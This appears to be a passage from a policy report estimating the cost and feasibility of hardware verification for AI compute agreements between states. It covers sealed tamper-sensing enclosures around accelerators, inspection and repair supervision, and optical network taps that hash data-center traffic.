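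Tamper sensors can be much cheaper, as in payment terminals, which also erase their keys when someone opens them. By rough trade figures, manufacturers ship about 100 million or more terminals a year, with simple models selling for less than $100 and better ones for a few hundred dollars. The sensors must cost less than the whole terminal, and in a $100 terminal with a screen and card reader, the mesh, switches and battery probably cost no more than $10–20.

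Sixteen million modules a year is closer to the production volume of payment terminals than to that of IBM's cryptographic cards. Even if the states spent $10 million on designing and certifying a case, this would add only 63 cents per module. The high price of a cryptographic card is therefore a poor guide to what a mass-produced case would cost. But payment terminals are built to resist thieves, who have far fewer resources than governments, so a case that is secure enough for a terminal may not be secure enough for a module. Petrie and Aarne think states could probably defeat even the best current enclosures, though nobody knows what it would cost them per device.

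### Cooling a sealed accelerator

A payment terminal produces very little heat, but a Blackwell accelerator produces up to 1,200 W. If the case encloses the accelerator, it must let that heat out without leaving an opening for a probe.

One option is to run the tamper mesh between the chip and its cooling plate. The temperature difference across such a layer is:

**temperature difference = heat × thickness / (conductivity × area)**

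Manufacturers often print meshes on plastic film. If a film 0.1 mm thick with a thermal conductivity of 0.2 W per meter per degree covered a package 70 mm on a side, the temperature difference across the film would be 122°C, which would destroy the chip. Aluminum nitride, a ceramic, conducts heat about 750 times as well, so even a layer 0.5 mm thick would add less than 1°C. The mesh would therefore have to be part of a ceramic plate, which costs more than film and has to fit each accelerator model.

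The alternative is to put the cooling plate inside the case and pipe liquid through the case wall. Removing 1,200 W of heat takes about 1.7 liters of water a minute if the water warms by 10°C. Designers could put bends or a porous metal filter in the pipes to block probes, or keep a closed loop inside the case and pass its heat to outside water through a heat exchanger. Air cooling is harder to secure because it needs larger openings.

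States could avoid the cooling problem by sealing only the module. An attacker could then tamper with the wires between the module and the accelerator, so the module's measurements would be less reliable.

### How many accelerators to put in one case

A larger case costs less per accelerator, but someone has to open it more often. Meta's training run for Llama 3 gives an idea of how often hardware fails. Petrie and Aarne report that the run used 16,000 H100s and had 466 interruptions in 54 days, 47 of them planned. Confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the rest, or about 327, which is roughly 0.14 per accelerator per year.

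If a third of these require someone to open the case, 4.6% of accelerators need such a repair each year. All the accelerators in the case stop during a repair. The table shows the cost of this idle time per accelerator, as a share of a $40,000 purchase price. The case prices are assumptions.

| Accelerators per case | Case and cooling, per accelerator | Openings per case per year | Idle time, one-day repair | Idle time, two-week repair |
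|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $150 | 0.05 | $5 | $71 |
| 4 (a tray) | $100 | 0.18 | $20 | $282 |
| 72 (a rack) | $50 | 3.3 | $363 | $5,080 |

One case per tray is slightly cheaper than individual cases if technicians can repair the tray on site within a day. If they have to send it to a secure workshop for two weeks, individual cases are much cheaper. A case around a whole rack is expensive either way, and an attacker who opened it would gain access to all 72 accelerators.

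Owners could instead leave broken accelerators in place and never open the case. At the same failure rate, 14% of the accelerators would be broken after three years. Over that period, owners would lose an average of about 7% of the computing power, worth $2,800 per accelerator, so supervised repairs make more sense.

The $400 assumed for a tray includes $50 for the mesh, sensors and battery, $150 for the metal case, and $200 for liquid fittings and a heat exchanger. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2019) describes a tamper-resistant box for several GPUs. It puts the cost of the controller, circuit boards and switch chips for eight GPUs at $2,779, or $347 per GPU, but does not price the case. The per-GPU cost is about twice the $175 estimated here for electronics, though the paper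 uses retail prices for the controller.

### Installation and inspection

A server maker could fit the module and case before shipping. At an assumed $100 an hour, fifteen minutes of work per accelerator would cost $25. Retrofitting a tray of four accelerators might take four hours, which would cost $100 per accelerator. At that rate, retrofitting all 34 million existing accelerators would take 34 million hours, twice the earlier estimate for a small module. Many older servers are air-cooled and hold eight accelerators, so they would need a different case.

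Inspectors would also have to check that the modules are present and intact. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, estimated that such inspections would cost less than those that states accept from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), or roughly the same, meaning up to ten times as much. The IAEA spends about €150 million a year on nuclear verification. Spread over 34 million accelerators, that is about $5 per accelerator per year, and ten times as much would be about $50.

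Baker's sampling calculation suggests a figure near the lower end. For a 90% chance of finding a violation that involves 10,000 accelerators in a fleet of 34 million, inspectors would have to examine about 7,800 a year. At $1,000 per examination, that would cost $7.8 million a year. Baker's original figures were much higher, at 58,000–580,000 chips a year, because they allowed for a fleet of 2.5 billion chips.

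Interruptions could cost more than the examinations themselves. Baker assumed that each examination would put 100 chips out of use for a day. At that rate, 7,800 examinations would take up 0.006% of the fleet's yearly computing, worth about $56 million at an assumed rental price of $3 per accelerator-hour. The examinations and interruptions together would cost about $2 per accelerator per year.

Baker's estimate also leaves out the work of supervising repairs to sealed cases. If 4.6% of 34 million accelerators need a repair each year, technicians will open about 1.6 million cases, or 4,300 a day. By comparison, the IAEA carries out about 2,900 inspections a year. If an inspector from each of two blocs watched every repair for an hour, the blocs would need about 1,700 full-time inspectors in total. At $200,000 each, this would cost $350 million a year, or $10 per accelerator. Cameras could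 reduce the number of inspectors, but an unsupervised repair would be an easy opportunity to tamper with the module.

### How much of the cost is silicon

The next table gives the cost per accelerator of the 7 nm design at 16 million a year, with four accelerators in each case.

| Part | Cost per accelerator | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon | $49 | 16% |
| Packaging and testing the chip | $20 | 7% |
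| Chip design, masks and certification | $6 | 2% |
| Circuit board, memory and connectors | $100 | 33% |
| Case and cooling | $100 | 33% |
| Installation in a new server | $25 | 8% |
| **Finished module** | **$300** | |

Running costs would add about $90 over four years: $48 for inspections and supervised repairs, $24 to replace the 2% of modules assumed to fail each year, and $20 for accelerators left idle during repairs. The total of about $390 is just under the $400 limit for a B300. For an H20, the finished module alone would cost two to three times the 1% limit but would still meet the 5% limit.

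The design also depends on high volume. Each module would cost about $394 before running costs if a million were made, and about $1,300 if 100,000 were made. A module with the small checker in the same case would cost about $160 at the reference volume, including $1.75 (about 1%) for silicon.

The estimates for the board and case are the least certain, and they affect the total cost most. Doubling both would raise the cost of the full design to $500, while doubling the wafer price would raise it only to about $350. Building and testing a few hundred sealed trays would therefore improve the estimate more than getting exact quotes from a foundry.

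## Monitoring groups of accelerators with existing parts

States might not need to make a new chip. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* proposes tapping the cables that leave a data center and those that connect its pods, using standard optical parts and FPGAs (configurable chips). Tapping only the outside connections would cost about $4 per accelerator. Also tapping the traffic between pods and to storage would raise this to roughly $240–340, about the same as the full flexHEG module. This would take 250,000–440,000 FPGAs a year instead of 16 million modules, but inspectors would see less of what the accelerators do.

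### How the taps collect evidence

A tap divides the traffic into blocks and computes a hash of each one. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The tap sends the inspectors only the hashes, and the operator keeps the original data and a record of which workload produced it.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes how inspectors later check this record by sampling. They pick some hashes at random, and the operator feeds the matching data into a sealed group of computers at the site. The computers check whether the data gives the same hashes, whether rerunning the declared workload gives the same output, and whether the workload followed the agreed rules. If all three checks pass, the computers release little more than the hashes they checked.

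The type of tap depends on how much delay is acceptable. A tap at the data center's boundary can hold each packet for a hundredth of a second, standardize its format and send it on, because someone waiting for a chatbot's answer would not notice the delay. The same delay would slow down accelerators training a model together, so the taps between pods are passive. A glass splitter diverts 5–10% of the light and lets the rest continue.

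### The data center's boundary

The cost estimate in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* starts from a pod of 256 H100s. Based on speeds published by the Chinese company DeepSeek, such a pod can write about 385,000 tokens (word fragments) a second. With its formatting, each token takes up about 250 bytes when the data center sends it to a user:

**385,000 × 250 bytes = 96 MB/s, or 0.77 Gb/s per pod**

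A site with 200,000 GPUs has about 780 of these pods, which together send 600 Gb/s. Real sites also send other traffic, so the estimate multiplies this by 100, to 60 Tb/s. Each FPGA can hash 400 Gb/s and needs two transceivers, which convert light into electrical signals and back.

| Part | Number | Price each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPGAs | 150 | $5,000 | $750,000 |
| Transceivers | 300 | $450 | $135,000 |
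| **Total** | | | **$885,000** |

This is $4.43 per accelerator and about 0.01% of the cost of xAI's Colossus 1, a site of this size that Epoch AI estimates at $9.3 billion. The total excludes casings, spares and installation, but even if these raised it tenfold, it would be only 0.1% of the site's cost. The cost per accelerator would be about the same at smaller sites, since one FPGA and two transceivers could cover 1,000 GPUs for $5,900. At $4.43 per accelerator, boundary taps for all 34 million existing accelerators would cost about $150 million.

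Storing the data could cost more than the taps. At 0.77 Gb/s, a pod produces about 3,000 terabytes a year. At an assumed $20 per terabyte, the disks to store that would cost $61,000, or about $240 per accelerator. However, nearly all of this data is repetitive formatting. The text is about 4 bytes per token, so storing only the text would cost less than $4 per accelerator per year. The operator would then need software that recreates the formatting exactly, because a single changed byte would give a different hash.

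Nobody has yet built the complete boundary device. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, present a detailed design and a software simulation. The simulation ran at 39 Mb/s, about a ten-thousandth of the speed each FPGA would need. They expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months and that its parts would cost less than the engineers' time. The hardware is less speculative than the simulation's speed suggests, because other researchers have built devices that clean up traffic in a similar way at 100 Gb/s, and the German stock exchange uses dozens of FPGA-based taps to record trading.

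### Traffic between pods and to storage

Much more data moves inside a data center than leaves it. The example pod has 256 fibers leading to other pods, with a combined capacity of about 205 Tb/s. Hashing all this traffic would be impractical, so the design puts a splitter on every fiber and examines a small random sample. An optical circuit switch, which redirects light from one fiber to another without converting it to electrical signals, connects one fiber at a time to an FPGA.

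The switch would cost an estimated $10,000–15,000 and the FPGA $5,000. With amplifiers and other parts, the total is about $25,000 per pod. That is 0.2% of the pod's $12 million share of the site's cost, or $98 per accelerator.

The FPGA would hash about 20 Gb/s, or 0.01% of the traffic. If each block of data has a 0.01% chance of being sampled, inspectors have a 99% chance of capturing at least one of 46,000 undeclared blocks, by the same formula as for altered chips. Pods that train a model together exchange updates at every step, so a long training run would easily produce more blocks than that.

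Storage traffic shows which models and datasets the accelerators load. It comes in bursts, so taps could hash all of it without matching the full capacity of every link. The example pod's storage links can carry 25.6 Tb/s. DeepSeek's data suggest that average traffic is about 6% of this, and the design provides for 12%, or 3 Tb/s.

*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* puts the cost of storage taps at 0.3–0.5% of the site's cost in the main text and 0.6–0.75% in an appendix. The parts it lists support the lower range. Three to six FPGAs at $5,000 each and $20,000–30,000 for optical receivers come to $35,000–60,000 per pod, or 0.3–0.5%. Replacing unsuitable transceivers would add about $40,000 and bring the total to 0.6–0.8%, close to the appendix's figure, although that figure is stated to exclude this work. The number of FPGAs may also be slightly low, since 3 Tb/s would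 take eight at the 400 Gb/s per FPGA assumed for the boundary.

The next table uses the lower range for storage.

| Traffic | FPGAs per pod | Cost per pod | Share of site cost | Cost per accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data center boundary | 0.2 | $1,100 | 0.01% | $4 |
| Between pods | 1 | $25,000 | 0.2% | $98 |
| Storage | 3–6 | $35,000–60,000 | 0.3–0.5% | $137–234 |
| **All three** | **4–7** | **$61,000–86,000** | **0.5–0.7%** | **$239–336** |

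With the appendix's figure for storage, all three would cost about $380–450 per accelerator. The percentages look lower than those for the other designs because they are shares of a total that includes the building, power supply and network. $239–336 is 0.8–1.5% of the price of an H100 alone, so full coverage is close to the 1% ideal but not clearly below it.

Some fibers are hard to tap. Many short links use multimode fiber, which is cheaper to run but leaves too little spare light for a splitter. Retrofitting one level of the network with suitable transceivers would cost about 1% of the cost of the site, but specifying them from the start would cost only about 0.1%. Google's TPU pods send light in both directions through the same fiber and also have little spare light. Even on suitable links, a splitter that takes 10% of the light could cause more failures, because some links already receive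 a weak signal, according to measurements from Meta's data centers. A brief fault on one link can interrupt a whole training run, so these failures could cost owners more than the taps.

### Supply of FPGAs and optical parts

At 256 accelerators per pod, 16 million accelerators make 62,500 pods. The existing stock of 34 million would make about 133,000.

| Part | Per pod | For new accelerators, per year | To retrofit the stock |
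|---|---|---|---|
| FPGAs | 4–7 | 250,000–440,000 | 530,000–930,000 |
| Optical circuit switches | 1 | 62,500 | 133,000 |
| Splitters | 320 | 20 million | 43 million |
| Replacement transceivers, if needed | up to 640 | up to 40 million | up to 85 million |

Boundary taps would need another 12,000 FPGAs a year. Larger pods would reduce all these numbers but keep more traffic inside each pod.

An appendix to *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* gives much higher worldwide totals for 15 million H100-equivalents, including 390,600 optical switches. At one switch per 256 accelerators, that many switches would cover 100 million accelerators. The corrected total for 15 million is about 58,600 switches, close to the yearly figure above.

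FPGA supply looks tight but manageable. Nobody publishes unit figures, but the same appendix estimates from revenue that manufacturers make a few million mid-range and high-end FPGAs a year. If they make two million, the taps would take 12–22% of a year's output. States could also design a custom chip for the taps. At the earlier figures for a 7 nm chip ($100 million up front and $69 per unit), this would become cheaper than buying $5,000 FPGAs after about 20,000 devices. But states would have to wait for a custom chip, and the main advantage of existing parts is that states can buy them now.

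Optical circuit switches are scarcer, and Cankaya names them as a possible bottleneck. Manufacturers shipped around 15,000 for data centers in 2025 and could have made about 20,000, according to Global Info Research's *Global Data Center All-Optical Switch Market 2026* (2026). The taps would need four times the number shipped, but production is growing quickly to meet demand from AI data centers. In February, Cignal AI (2026), a market research firm, roughly tripled its estimate of the 2026 market because of Google's TPU clusters. By July, Cignal AI (2026) was forecasting a market of more than $8 billion by 2030, with more than 20 suppliers and new demand from Nvidia's networks. At the average 2025 price of $85,000, $8 billion would buy about 94,000 switches.

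The tap needs a simpler switch than most of these, because it only has to choose one fiber out of 256. The estimate of $10,000–15,000 is extrapolated from the retail price of a smaller model, so a manufacturer's quote would be valuable. If states had to pay $85,000 for the switch, the cost of tapping the traffic between pods would rise from 0.2% to about 0.8% of the site's cost.

Transceivers could delay a retrofit even more. Up to 85 million would need replacing, which is more than a year's world output of the fastest types (71 million in 2026, according to one forecast). Data centers are already competing for them. IEEE ComSoc's *Impact of optical component shortages & bottlenecks explained + Hyperscaler’s CAPEX* (2026) reports severe shortages of high-speed optical parts, which have led cloud companies to buy from five to seven suppliers instead of two or three. New pods are easier to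 equip because buyers can order suitable transceivers instead of the ones they would have bought anyway.

### The case against a jointly trusted chip

Cankaya argues that researchers should largely stop trying to make processors that two rival states can both trust. Nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build trusted electronics for inspections, and by Cankaya's account they succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Inspection alone gives little assurance because changes to a chip's doping can be hidden, as described earlier.

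Cankaya instead proposes that each state use its own devices. The splitter described earlier lets the other side recompute whatever those devices send. Suppose American inspectors install an American tap in a Chinese data center. After the splitter, the signal passes through a Chinese device that converts it to electricity and back to light, which removes anything hidden in the light. A second splitter returns a copy to the American tap, which checks that the Chinese device did not change the data.

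Each state supplies its own computers to examine the evidence, and they release a verdict only if their results match, much like the modules with chips from several makers. Both states have to inspect only the optical parts and enclosures. The simplest splitter is two strands of glass fused together, which an inspector can check with a microscope.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes another design in which neither side has to trust the other's hardware. The inspectors' device records commitments to encrypted traffic, and the operator must later show that a permitted computation would have produced a randomly chosen output. The better the computation predicts that output, the less information from undeclared work the output could contain.

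With these designs, the states would not need to build or reserve a joint production line, which would cost about $75 million a year in oversight alone. They also would not need to pay the one-off cost of $20 million for a guarantee processor or examine thousands of finished chips. But each state would still need chips that it trusts, and by Cankaya's standard, a state should trust only processors made and assembled on its own territory.

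That standard would be hard to meet with today's FPGAs. American companies dominate the market for fast ones, but TSMC makes many of them in Taiwan. China would need far more FPGAs than the United States because it would be monitoring the larger fleet. If China's share of the 16 million accelerators is the 2.1 million expected from Chinese vendors, American inspectors would need 33,000–57,000 FPGAs a year and Chinese inspectors would need 220,000–380,000. China might have to considerably expand its own production of fast FPGAs or accept a slower rollout.

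### Duplicate equipment and guards

The operator needs equipment to recompute the hashes. Buying as many FPGAs as the inspectors do would add $20,000–35,000 per pod, or $78–137 per accelerator. Ordinary servers might cost less, and they could be used because the check does not have to happen immediately. Both sides also need computers to rerun sampled workloads.

Physical security matters more in this design than in one with a sealed module on each accelerator. The taps are useful only if all communication passes through them, so inspectors have to make sure the site has no other connections. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) estimates that the equipment for this would cost 0.1–0.5% of the price of the monitored racks, not counting guards and inspections.

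Guards would be affordable at large sites but expensive per accelerator at small ones. Keeping one post staffed around the clock costs about $1 million a year, using the staffing and pay assumed earlier for factory observers. Ten posts would cost $50 per accelerator per year at a site with 200,000 accelerators, but $1,000 per accelerator per year at a site with 10,000. Small sites would therefore have to rely mainly on cameras and occasional visits.

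The states also need a procedure for when a hash or a rerun workload does not match, because the cause could be cheating, a software bug or a random hardware error. Cankaya warns that an agreement could collapse if inspectors treated every fault as a violation, but that accepting every excuse would make cheating easier. Tests on real hardware would show how often innocent mismatches occur.

### What the taps cannot see

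Optical taps do not capture traffic on copper cables. Nvidia uses copper to connect the 72 GPUs in a rack and plans racks with 576. As racks grow, more of the communication between accelerators will stay inside them. Tapping copper would require a modified switch chip or signal repeater, so its manufacturer would have to cooperate. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that this would be costly and take at least a year before production could start.

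Baker and colleagues think that taps farther from the accelerators may be less valuable because they capture less data. They think such taps might work better as a supplement to rerunning workloads than as an independent guarantee. Small margins of error may, they say, require a tap on every chip. That would be difficult because engineers would have to modify some of the fastest and most proprietary connections in the data center.

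Cankaya and colleagues argue that a computation is useful outside a data center only if instructions enter and results leave. If inspectors can account for everything that crosses the boundary, they do not need to see every exchange between accelerators. To account for it all, they would have to rerun workloads very exactly, because any output they cannot reproduce leaves some doubt about what it contains. Cankaya and colleagues call exact reruns the main unsolved problem. Recent software can make AI models give identical outputs each time under fixed conditions, but operators would have to use it and keep detailed records.

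Encryption could also reduce what the taps reveal. Most operators can store the keys and use them later to decrypt sampled data. Nvidia is moving toward hardware that hides the keys even from the operator, so an agreement might have to forbid that feature on tapped links.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much undeclared computing a state can tolerate. If the danger comes only from training runs that use many pods for months, taps at the boundary, on storage, and between pods could provide strong evidence. If a few racks are enough to do serious harm, states would need to monitor individual accelerators or servers. Faster chips and more efficient training methods reduce the number of racks needed for a given result, so taps may become less adequate over time.

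The taps could still be useful while states develop something more precise. Cankaya suggests installing taps at the boundary first, then on storage within about a year, and between pods over several years as the supply of optical parts grows. A new guarantee processor would probably not reach data centers before mid-2028, and boundary taps could monitor many data centers by then.
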